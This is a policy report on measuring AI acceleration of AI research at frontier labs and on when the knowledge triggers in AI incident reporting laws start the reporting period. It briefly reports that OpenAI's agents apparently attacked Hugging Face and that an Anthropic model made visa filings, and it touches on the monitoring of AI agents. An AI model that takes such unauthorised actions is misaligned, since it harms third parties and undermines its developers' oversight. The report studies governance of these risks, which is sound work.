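Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* noted that the company acknowledges the risk in having AI evaluate AI-generated work. A rater that has only written records may miss some of the human contribution. For example, an engineer who writes "Claude fixed the training run" on Slack may leave out the hour she spent working out what to ask for. An outside evaluator could check for this with fairly little effort by having people rate a random sample of the same projects.

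A harder problem is that the index can rise without Claude taking over any work that people used to do. Suppose a laboratory's staff do 100 units of research, and Claude adds 35 that nobody would otherwise have attempted, without speeding up the staff's own work. Claude then leads 35 of 135 units, or 26 percent. The laboratory's gain depends on what those 35 units are worth, which the index doesn't measure.

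The index is still the published figure that best fits the word "automate". AL4 also comes close to the autonomy reading of "unprompted", since the model works from a general instruction without step-by-step direction. But it describes a company, whereas the clause refers to "a covered model". Staff at a large laboratory use several models over six months, so the developer would have to work out which one led the work.

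OpenAI makes a similar claim with a different measure. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", defined as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. OpenAI might therefore count as a success a task that a rater using Epoch's scale would call collaboration. For the bill, the content of the interventions matters more than their number, because a person who approves a purchase of computing time has contributed little to the research, while one who notices that an experiment is testing the wrong thing may have rescued it.

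### Tests of research ability

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

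The rise from 3 to 52 is strong evidence that the models improved at this kind of work. The figure of 52 is much less informative on its own. Anthropic warns that it depends on how much the starting code can be improved, and warns against reading it as a speed-up in real training. Engineers have usually already tuned the code for a large training run, so a model will find less to fix.

In another experiment, Claude agents worked on the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic measured how much they could close the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieved when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale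 models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. A clear score helps agents greatly because they can try hundreds of ideas and keep whatever raises it, but many research questions have no such score.

Agents did worse on more open questions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they are consistent with Anthropic's view that its models still lag well behind people in choosing goals.

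Anthropic has also tried to measure judgement directly. It deliberately chose 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed a model only what came before the detour, and asked for the next step. A second model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview won 64 percent in April 2026. But at 127 other moments, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time.

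Tests like these come closest to meeting the clause's words "has demonstrated the ability", if success on a test task is enough. A developer would find it hard to dismiss the training-code result as no evidence. It could more reasonably argue that speeding up one small program is not a *material* acceleration of AI research, and the open-ended tests are too few or too artificial to settle the point.

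### From faster tasks to faster research

A company can write eight times as much code without doing eight times as much research. Kwa (2026) tried to work out what the eightfold rise at Anthropic implies. Suppose code output grows by a factor *M*, and researchers spent a share *β* of their time on coding before AI. In the simplest model he used, each researcher's total output then grows by a factor of

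*U* = *M*^*β*.

If *M* is 8 and *β* is one half, *U* is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This exceeds the limit of 2 under Amdahl's law because researchers in Kwa's model can change how they divide their work.

The eightfold rise in code output is some evidence for his version. If Anthropic's engineers had kept the same mix of work, output could at most have doubled, so either they changed how they work or much of the new code is worth little.

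He also varied how easily code can replace other kinds of work, and *U* changed little. If code is a poor substitute, the eightfold rise implies that coding became about 23 times as fast and now takes up 17 percent of researchers' time, which gives a *U* of 2.75. If code is a good substitute, the rise implies that coding became about 5 times as fast and takes up 83 percent of their time, which gives a *U* of 2.91.

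The quality of the code matters more. In a 2025 METR experiment, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Claude's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the real increase at Anthropic is about 4.4-fold, and a version of the model in which AI helps less with high-stakes code gives a *U* between 1.8 and 2.1. Researchers may also write more code because it now takes less effort. Kwa's examples from METR include redoing a project's entire statistical method for one check. He credits Tom Cunningham with the name "Cadillac tasks" for such work.

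Anthropic reports that in April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The supervising engineer estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic gives this as an example of work that otherwise wouldn't have been done. If so, the company benefited from the fixes, perhaps greatly, but didn't save four years of work.

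More productive researchers still have to share the same chips, so the overall pace of research rises by less than their productivity. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, who suggests that the pace is roughly proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times compute to the power 0.45. If *U* is 2.8 and AI adds no compute, the pace rises by a factor of about 1.8. For it to double, each researcher would have to become about 3.5 times as productive. On these assumptions, eight times as much code less than doubles the pace of research. If the code is as wordy as METR's experiment suggests, the factor drops to between 1.4 and 1.5.

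Kwa's exponents are rough guesses, and his model leaves out any help AI gives with reading, planning or writing. Including that help would raise the result. His central estimate for *U* is about 2.5. Without falsifying any data, a developer could choose plausible assumptions that give a low estimate to avoid reporting, or a high one to impress investors.

### Staff estimates and controlled trials

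Developers can avoid the modelling by asking staff how much AI helps them. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees on its research teams to compare their output using Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about 4 times as much. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, by the autumn users of the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. The autumn figure came from interviews and informal Slack polls.

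Respondents to such a poll have to imagine working without AI, and there is good reason to distrust their answers. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced open-source developers could use AI on a randomly chosen set of their programming tasks but not on the rest. Afterwards they thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. The models they used are now long out of date, and Kwa attributes part of the slowdown to the developers' inexperience with AI tools, so the experiment is weak evidence about the speed of research in 2026. It is still the best evidence that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. Anthropic itself expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff reported.

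Randomly choosing the tasks on which people may use AI is the most reliable way to find out what would have happened without it, because the two sets of tasks should otherwise be alike. But METR could not repeat the trial with newer tools because developers so strongly preferred to keep using AI. In a METR survey, engineers and researchers reported that AI roughly doubled their productivity.

Even a successful trial would measure AI's effect on individual tasks, not on a laboratory's overall progress. Researchers in a laboratory share the same supply of chips, so if those with AI ran extra experiments, the comparison group would wait longer for chips and AI would appear more helpful than it was. Measuring AI's effect on a whole company would require an identical company that didn't use it.

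### Estimating what AI contributed

METR used the next best method, which was to compare Anthropic's recent progress with its earlier progress. The equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked at the company for eleven weeks to produce METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

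The assessment found that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index has grown at an estimated 1.9 times its earlier rate (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

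Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

The estimate also depends on models that outsiders can't see. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi writes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. He thinks one could argue from public models alone that the pace had hardly changed, apart from a single jump when Mythos appeared. This is a strong reason for a reporting duty to cover internal use, since regulators who relied on released models might conclude that nothing unusual was happening.

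A doubling of the pace does not prove that AI caused it, because a company can also speed up by hiring better researchers, buying more chips or having an unusually good idea. Training compute was already growing steadily before October 2025, so only a change in its growth rate could explain the acceleration. METR is confident that faster compute growth was not the cause. It thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025, but guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

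If the pace has exactly doubled and AI is responsible for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old one, so AI has multiplied it by 2/1.2, or about 1.7. If the pace has tripled, the same share gives 3/1.4, or about 2.1. METR's estimates therefore don't settle whether AI has doubled Anthropic's pace. The comparison period also matters, because Anthropic's staff were already using AI before October 2025. AI's contribution would be larger if measured against a company with no AI.

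In April 2026, Anthropic described its acceleration as "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling" and said it was concentrated in engineering rather than research judgement. It did not publish the method behind that statement. In September it still did not find a sustained doubling due to AI, although by thezvi's account it put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. A company can truthfully report no AI-attributable doubling while its models improve twice as fast as before, if enough of the increase in pace has other causes.

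Whether a model has crossed a company threshold can depend on such distinctions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Moran's bill avoids part of this difficulty because it requires a material acceleration rather than a doubling, so a factor of 1.7 would probably be enough. METR's assessment is the most direct evidence Anthropic holds on the overall pace of AI development. A developer could object that the assessment describes several models, including three unreleased ones that finished training between July and October, and doesn't isolate any one model's contribution. That objection would be stronger against a report about a particular model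 than against the conclusion that some covered model has materially accelerated research.

The public can check little of this because Anthropic, which had the right to redact confidential information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would be commercially harmful and would give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a fair argument against publication, but it is weak against a confidential report to the Commerce Department because the bill would exempt such a report from disclosure laws.

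### Standard measures

OpenAI proposed a federal framework in which CAISI would measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Shortly afterwards, in June 2026, Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy research group, raised a more basic objection in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, which was that there is no agreed way to measure such progress. The proposal left CAISI to develop a method later, together with the companies it would be measuring. Khan (2026) argued that a duty to monitor something the field cannot yet define "cannot bind anyone until the measurement exists".

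That argument is persuasive when applied to a duty to measure, but less so when applied to Moran's bill, which requires developers to report evidence rather than a score. An internal memo reporting that a model has cut research time by a third can be evidence even if every laboratory measures research time differently. Without an agreed measure, though, officials would struggle to compare reports from different companies or to penalize a developer that decided its own evidence fell short of "material".

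Anthropic's September measurements partly address Khan's criticism. Besides the automation index, the company proposed that laboratories publish how well they oversee their AI agents and how they divide their computing power. It plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures. It also concedes that no standard method exists, so two companies with identical research could get different scores if one kept fuller records or used a model that gives higher ratings. Of the three proposed measures, only the index concerns how much AI contributes to research, and none measures how much faster the research goes.

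Regulations could instead require developers to submit data that officials can use to make their own estimate. The data METR received would be a good starting point: benchmark scores for unreleased models, spending on running AI agents, changes in headcount, and training compute. A developer could supply these every quarter without deciding how much of its progress was due to AI. Commerce could then apply one method to every company, though it would need staff who can do the work that took METR's team eleven weeks.

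## Knowledge, reasonable belief and the start of the reporting period

A company can hold figures like these for months before anyone there concludes that a model has materially accelerated AI research. Whether it has broken a reporting law by then depends on what starts the reporting period. Under Moran's bill, the seven-day period starts with knowledge or reasonable belief. Under other texts, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, becomes aware of it or learns certain facts, so a report on the same events can be overdue under one text and not due for weeks under another.

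### Six kinds of trigger

Suppose a thief copies the weights of a covered model on 1 March, and the developer finds out gradually over the next two weeks. The table lists the possible triggers, starting with the least demanding for the developer.

| Trigger | What it requires | Event in the example | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual knowledge | Awareness of the fact | A researcher finds the weights for sale and confirms that they match | 14 March |
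| Reasonable belief | A belief that the facts support | The head of security concludes that someone has probably stolen the weights | 11 March |
| Facts that would support a reasonable belief | The facts, whether or not anyone draws the conclusion | An engineer learns that a huge file went to an unknown server from the account of an employee on leave, but assumes it was a faulty backup | 8 March |
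| Reason to suspect | Facts that would make a careful person check | The engineer notices an unusually large transfer | 5 March |
| Constructive knowledge | Knowledge that the developer should have had | An alarm would have alerted staff, but the company had switched it off to save money | 2 March |
| None (the duty ignores state of mind) | Only the event itself | The thief copies the weights | 1 March |

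Knowledge requires the fact to be true, whereas a reasonable belief can be mistaken. If the transfer turned out to be a backup, the developer would never have known of a theft, but its head of security would still have reasonably believed that one had occurred. Moran's bill would require a report anyway, which the developer could correct later.

On 8 March the engineer had facts that would have convinced most people that someone had stolen the weights, but he concluded otherwise. He didn't believe there had been a theft, so a court had no such belief to assess for reasonableness. Under a trigger based on possession of the facts, his conclusion would not matter.

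Three days earlier he knew only that a file was large. AI companies move large files every day, so the size was a reason to check but not to believe that a theft had happened. American law similarly lets police briefly stop someone on reasonable suspicion but requires probable cause, a stronger ground, for an arrest.

A company can have constructive knowledge without having any of the facts. A court would ask whether a careful developer would have left the alarm on. Under a duty that applied regardless of state of mind, the court would not ask even that. With a 72-hour deadline, the report would be due on 4 March, the day before anyone at the company noticed anything.

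### Trigger wording and deadlines

| Text | The reporting period starts when the developer | Time allowed | Rule for urgent danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | "knows, or reasonably believes" that reportable activity has occurred | 7 days, or less if the Secretary decides | "Expedited reporting", with no period stated |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | "learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | 24 hours |
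| SB 53 | Discovers the incident | 15 days | 24 hours |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Makes "a determination" that an incident has occurred, or learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| SB 315 | Learns facts sufficient for a reasonable belief | 72 hours | 24 hours |
| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | "becomes aware" of an incident | 15 days | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | No state of mind specified | Without undue delay | None |
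| EU Code of Practice | Becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | Shorter periods for some kinds of harm |

SB 53 has one of the longest reporting periods and one of the latest starting points. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), its formal title, requires a report within 15 days "of discovering the critical safety incident". A California Assembly summary gives the deadline as 15 days "of the incident", which would start the period whether or not the developer knew, but the statute's wording prevails. "Discovering" most naturally means finding out, so it is close to actual knowledge. Because theft of weights counts only if it results in death or injury, a developer could know about a theft in March and not discover a critical safety incident until June, when it learned that someone had used the stolen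 model in an attack that injured people.

New York's amended law has two starting points for its 72-hour reporting period. According to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), the period runs either "from a determination" that an incident has occurred or from when the developer learns facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief that one has. If a developer learns such facts on a Monday and determines on Friday that they amount to an incident, the report is due on Thursday under the reasonable-belief provision but the following Monday under the determination provision. The statute joins the two with "or" and doesn't specify which one controls. The better reading is that the earlier deadline applies, because otherwise a developer could make the reasonable-belief provision useless by postponing its determination.

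The law the governor first signed worded the first starting point differently, as "learning of the incident", according to the National Law Review. A company can learn of an incident without meaning to, but it usually makes a determination through a procedure it controls. The change matters only if a court lets developers rely on the later date.

Illinois uses only the test based on facts. The Illinois General Assembly included it in the engrossed bill, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, confirms that the enacted version kept it. The FRONTIER Act has nearly identical wording, so large developers would face much the same trigger under three of the texts.

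The 24-hour rules differ in what a developer must discover before the period begins. In the three state laws, it begins when a developer discovers that an incident "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury". In the FRONTIER Act text in the U.S. House of Representatives, it begins when the developer discovers an incident "that poses" such a risk. A developer that discovered the incident but did not recognise the risk would have a defence under the state wording, but probably not under the federal wording. The federal bill also requires the 24-hour report to go to law enforcement, and applies the ordinary 72-hour duty "except as provided" in the urgent rule. Read literally, this could excuse a developer from telling Commerce about the most urgent incidents, which the sponsors are very unlikely to have wanted.

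The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) directs the Department of Homeland Security to write a rule requiring a report within 15 days after a company "becomes aware" of an incident. Awareness normally means actual knowledge, though the rule could define it further. The bill excuses minor violations and technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. A company that filed a few days late might rely on that provision, but it is unclear whether a late report counts as minor.

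Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. It doesn't mention knowledge, but a delay is hardly undue if the developer had no chance to notice the incident. The Code of Practice sets periods that run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The developer needs only to suspect that the model caused the harm, provided the suspicion is reasonably likely to be right. The separate duty to notify the Commission about a model with high impact capabilities can start without any knowledge, because the two-week period can run from when the model meets the condition.

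None of these texts expressly includes a constructive knowledge standard. A developer that never looked for a reportable capability might therefore owe no report under most of them, even if a careful developer would have looked.

### The second belief in the AI-research clause

The general trigger for every item on the list is that the developer knows or reasonably believes that reportable activity has occurred. The AI-research clause adds a second test of belief, under which a model's ability to accelerate AI research is reportable only "where the model developer knows, or reasonably believes" that such developments "could have serious implications" for national security or public safety. In the bill that Moran introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, no other kind of reportable activity depends on the developer's opinion in this way, although the subparagraph on theft of weights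 includes a test of whether the developer "reasonably assesses" that an attempt could have succeeded.

Subparagraphs (C) and (E), on cyberattacks and weapons, require a capability that "could pose serious risks", which is a test of the capability itself. If a developer sincerely thought that a model able to shut down power stations posed no serious risk, officials could use outside evidence to show that it did. Under the AI-research clause, however, a developer that sincerely thought faster AI research had no bearing on national security would have nothing to report, even if officials disagreed.

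The general trigger makes this contrast a little weaker, because a developer could argue that it doesn't "know" a reportable cyber capability has occurred until it recognizes the serious risk, which is part of the description. American courts usually answer that people know something when they are aware of the facts, even if they don't realize that the facts fit a legal definition. The Supreme Court took this approach in *Bryan v. United States* (1998), a case about unlicensed gun sales. But whether a risk is serious is partly a matter of judgement, so a court might give the developer some benefit of the doubt. For AI research, the developer doesn't need that argument, because the clause makes the developer's belief a condition.

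The leading developers would struggle to deny holding the second belief. The clause requires only a belief that the developments "could" have serious "implications", and these companies have said so publicly, for example in OpenAI's safety framework and Amodei's call for a slower pace. Officials could use such statements to show that a company held the belief before its model had the ability.

A company could reply that it was worried about an intelligence explosion, not about a model that shortens research projects by a third. The words "such developments" allow this reply because they could refer to the acceleration the company observed, to the compression of timelines or to the stronger systems that might follow. A developer that has never published anything about the subject has an easier defence, so the same ability could be reportable at a company that discusses the danger openly but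 not at one that has stayed silent.

### Developers that fail to draw the conclusion

Suppose a developer has test results that would persuade any competent researcher that its model doubles the speed of AI research. Its managers read them and honestly conclude, for no good reason, that the tests must be faulty. "Reasonably believes" doesn't seem to cover this company, because "reasonably" only limits which beliefs count, and the managers don't believe the model has this capability.

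Drafters who want to cover such a company can use well-known wording. SB 53's whistleblower provisions contain two formulas. They protect an employee who reports to the authorities with "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger. The internal reporting channel requires only that the employee "believes in good faith" that the information indicates such a danger. The first formula requires grounds for a belief, and the second requires an honest belief. "Reasonably believes", in Moran's bill, most naturally requires both.

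The FRONTIER Act would cover the managers because they have learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, regardless of what they concluded from those facts, but it would not cover a company that had never run the tests, even if it was unreasonable not to run them.

The gap in Moran's bill may be narrower in practice than its text suggests. Companies rarely admit that they believed something awkward, so judges and juries infer it from what people saw and did. In *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994), the Supreme Court required proof that a prison official actually knew of a serious risk to an inmate, but held that a court could infer this knowledge from the risk being obvious. Officials enforcing the bill could similarly argue that managers who read such clear results must have believed them. The managers' best answer would be evidence of what they did next. Ordering new tests would support their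 claim that they did not believe the results, but quietly moving more research to the model would not.

Guidelines under the bill could list facts, such as a given result on a standard test, that the Secretary will normally treat as showing a reasonable belief. They could not easily remove the need for a belief, since Congress would have written that requirement into the statute. The Secretary must also design the reporting requirements for cases in which the facts are still incomplete, which suggests that a developer should not wait for certainty. A report must include "known or suspected" causes, but a suspicion alone would not require a developer to report.

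The Secretary must consider the developer's culpability and good-faith efforts to comply when setting the penalty, so a company that honestly misjudged a difficult result would probably pay much less than one that hid it.

### Whose knowledge counts as the company's

When a law refers to a company's knowledge, it has to mean what individual people know, but the reporting provisions of these bills and state laws don't specify which people. American courts would probably start from agency law, the body of rules about people who act for others. It generally attributes to a company what an employee knows if the fact is material to that employee's duties. The knowledge of a researcher whose job is to measure how much a model helps would therefore count, but that of an employee with unrelated duties who overheard the same finding probably would not.

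There is an exception for employees who act entirely against the company's interests. If an engineer stole the weights to sell them, a court would not normally treat the company as knowing about the theft just because he did. The reporting period would start when somebody else found out.

Knowledge can also be spread among several people, none of whom knows enough alone. The leading American case is *United States v. Bank of New England*, decided by a federal appeals court in 1987. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than that by handing a teller several cheques at once, each for less than $10,000, and the bank filed no reports on time. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what all its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew part of the reporting requirement and another knew the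 rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction, reasoning that companies divide knowledge among employees and should not escape liability by doing so.

Other courts have been more cautious. In *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.* (2010), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., rejected a similar instruction in a case about false claims for government money, concerned that a company could be liable for fraud even if no individual employee knew that a claim was false. A court reading Moran's bill would have to choose between these approaches or distinguish them. Like the banking law, the bill requires reports, but its penalty of up to $2 million a day is a reason for caution.

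Pooling employees' knowledge helps more to show that a company has learned certain facts than to show that it holds a belief. Suppose one engineer knows that a model finished a research project in 3 days, and a planner in another department knows that similar projects used to take 30. Together these facts suggest a tenfold speed-up. If a court pools them, the company has arguably learned facts sufficient for a reasonable belief, which is the trigger in the FRONTIER Act. Pooling is a weaker argument under a "reasonably believes" trigger, because neither employee believes that the model has sped up research, and combining their facts doesn't create that belief.

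Whether a court pools what different employees know and believe could matter more for the second belief in the AI-research clause. A researcher may believe that a model speeds up research but have no view about national security, while a policy adviser at the same company believes that any such speed-up would affect national security but hasn't heard of this one. If a court pooled beliefs as well as facts, it would find both tests met. If it required one person to hold both beliefs, it would not, and a company could avoid reporting by keeping its researchers and policy staff apart.

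#### Information that only a machine has read

Much of what an AI company records passes through software before any person sees it. Agency law generally treats software as a tool rather than as someone whose knowledge counts as the company's, so a dashboard that nobody has opened is poor evidence that the company "knows" the facts it displays. The company probably has not "learned" those facts either, though officials would have a better argument that it had if the software had alerted the responsible manager and he had ignored the alert.

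People at Anthropic review only a tiny share of the records that its monitors flag, so the company holds a great deal of information that no employee has learned. Under a constructive-knowledge trigger, the reporting duty would depend on whether the company should have reviewed more of them. The triggers in Moran's bill and the FRONTIER Act don't include this test. Under those triggers, a company that relied more heavily on AI to monitor other AI could be treated as knowing less, even though it held more evidence.

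#### Wilful blindness

A developer that suspects the truth can't always avoid knowledge by refusing to confirm it. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company had copied a rival's deep fryer and hired a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness could take the place of knowledge if a person both believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court expressly distinguished this from recklessness and negligence.

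If an AI company's research director believed that a new model could probably run research projects alone, and cancelled the planned test to avoid having a result to report, both conditions would be met. If he cancelled it because the company needed the chips elsewhere, the second condition would not be met. A director who had never considered the question would not meet the first condition, even if every competitor tested for this ability. Officials would usually need emails or testimony to show why a company had dropped a test, and the company could nearly always cite the cost as its reason.

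The willful blindness doctrine matters most for triggers that require actual knowledge, such as "becomes aware" and perhaps "discovering". It matters less for Moran's bill, because a director who believes, on good evidence, that something is highly probable arguably already has a reasonable belief. Officials then wouldn't have to prove that he avoided the test on purpose.

### A speed-up in AI research, day by day

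Suppose a developer's new model starts to shorten the developer's research projects. On day 0, an internal dashboard shows that recent projects took 40 percent less time than earlier ones. On day 10, a researcher who measures productivity writes a memo concluding that the model caused the change. A safety committee agrees on day 20. On day 24, the company's lawyer advises that the speed-up could have serious implications for national security.

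Assume the acceleration is material and the other conditions of the AI-research clause are met. Only Moran's bill lists this ability as reportable, so the remaining rows show how each trigger would work if a legislature applied it to the same facts.

| Trigger wording | Likely start | Report due | Another arguable start |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-research clause, with both beliefs | Day 24 | Day 31 | Day 10, if the company already believed that such a speed-up could affect national security |
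| Moran's general trigger alone | Day 10 | Day 17 | Day 20 |
| FRONTIER Act and SB 315: facts sufficient for a belief | Day 10 | Day 13 | Day 0, if someone read the dashboard and could rule out other causes |
| RAISE Act: a determination, or sufficient facts | Day 10 | Day 13 | Day 20, if the developer may wait for its own determination |
| SB 53: discovering | Day 10 | Day 25 | Day 20 |
| AI Kill Switch Act: becoming aware | Day 10 | Day 25 | Day 20 |
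| EU Code: awareness of involvement in an incident | None | None | None, because no harm has occurred |

Most of the triggers would not start the reporting period on day 0. The dashboard gives a reason to investigate but not yet a sound basis for believing that the model is responsible, because the projects might have been easier than usual or the company might have bought more chips. A trigger based on reason to suspect would start the period on day 0 if anyone had looked at the dashboard. A trigger based on constructive knowledge could start it then even if nobody had looked, provided that a careful developer would have been watching.

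The company would probably argue that the reporting period starts on day 20 rather than day 10, because one researcher's memo is only a hypothesis until the committee has reviewed it. That is plausible if the committee checked the data or asked for another experiment. If it only read the memo and agreed, it added no evidence, and the researcher's belief on day 10 was as reasonable as the committee's on day 20. If the period always started with the committee's decision, developers could gain weeks by scheduling committee meetings less often.

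The last four days raise a different problem because legal advice starts the period, and attorney-client privilege usually protects that advice from disclosure. Moran's bill preserves the privilege for developers that report. The company could give day 24 as the date of discovery in its report, and officials would have trouble checking it. A company that never asked its lawyer might claim that it never formed the second belief.

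If the company reported on day 31 and a court decided that the period had started on day 10, the report would be 14 days late. Because each day late counts as a separate offence, the maximum penalty would be about $28 million. A cautious officer would treat the researcher's memo as the start of the period, file by day 17 and add the committee's findings later.

### OpenAI and the Hugging Face breach

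The dates of the Hugging Face breach are better documented than those of most AI incidents. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and it announced this on Tuesday 21 July. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), published that Thursday, refers to "Tuesday's revelation".

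SB 53 was the only American text in force, and it probably didn't cover a breach that injured nobody. The dates are still useful for comparing the triggers, assuming each text covered the incident.

- A duty of 72 hours that ignored state of mind would have required a report by 14 July, counting from the start of the attack. That was six days before OpenAI identified its agents.
- The FRONTIER Act's 72 hours would have ended on 23 July at the latest.
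- The EU Code's five days for a serious cybersecurity breach would have ended on 25 July.
- Moran's seven days would have ended on 27 July, or sooner if the Secretary required expedited reporting because the danger was continuing.
- The 15 days in SB 53 and the AI Kill Switch Act would have ended on 4 August.

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July came before all of these deadlines except the first. It would not have satisfied the reporting duties, because each text requires a report to a named authority or office and most specify what the report must contain. But a company that can explain an incident to the public within a day could presumably send the same explanation to a regulator.

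The 20 July finding that the agents had "likely" been responsible fits "reasonably believes" well. Under "becomes aware" or "discovering", OpenAI could have argued that it needed confirmation before the reporting period began, but its public statement on 21 July means that argument would have delayed the start very little.

The FRONTIER Act's trigger could have applied earlier. If an OpenAI employee had read Hugging Face's disclosure on 16 July and had also seen matching records of the agents' activity, the company would have had sufficient facts that day. Its report would have been due on 19 July, a day before it drew the conclusion. If nobody had read the records, the company had probably not learned the facts, and the later date would apply. An investigator would need to know who had opened which records between 11 and 20 July, and could learn this only from OpenAI's internal access logs.

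The delay was longer for the visa filings that Anthropic's model made in May and August, which the company disclosed in October. If the duty applied regardless of the company's state of mind, even a 15-day reporting period for the May filings would have expired before the August filings began. The deadline under any knowledge-based trigger would depend on the day someone at Anthropic first noticed the filings.

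## How other reporting laws use knowledge triggers

American companies already face several of the knowledge triggers in the AI texts, and regulators have had decades to see how companies respond. The table compares five federal reporting regimes, which cover dangerous consumer products, toxic chemicals, suspicious bank transactions, faulty medical devices and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals.

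| Regime | What starts the duty | Deadline | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer Product Safety Act, section 15(b) | Obtaining information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a product is dangerously defective | 24 hours, after up to 10 working days of investigation if the facts are unclear | Any employee able to appreciate the information, plus whatever a careful company would have found out |
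| Toxic Substances Control Act, section 8(e) | Obtaining information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that a chemical presents a substantial risk | "Immediately", which the regulator generally treats as 30 days | Any officer or employee able to appreciate the information |
| Bank Secrecy Act, suspicious activity reports | The bank "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that a transaction of $5,000 or more involves crime or has no apparent lawful purpose | 30 days from detection, or 60 if the bank can't identify a suspect | No special rule, but the bank must monitor transactions |
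| Medical device reporting, 21 CFR Part 803 | Becoming aware of information that "reasonably suggests" that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way likely to do so if repeated | 30 days, or 5 working days in urgent cases | Generally any employee |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 | The company "reasonably believes" that a covered incident has occurred | 72 hours, and 24 hours after paying a ransom | Unsettled until the final rule appears |

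The product and chemical laws use nearly the same trigger as the FRONTIER Act, while the 2022 cyber law uses the same words as Moran's bill.

### Information that supports a conclusion

Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act applies to companies that make, import, distribute or sell consumer products. They must inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) when they obtain information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that it creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The duty applies even if nobody at the company has drawn that conclusion. The Justice Department's *Two Corporate Executives Sentenced in First-Ever Criminal Prosecution for Failure to Report* explains that the duty also binds individual directors, officers and agents.

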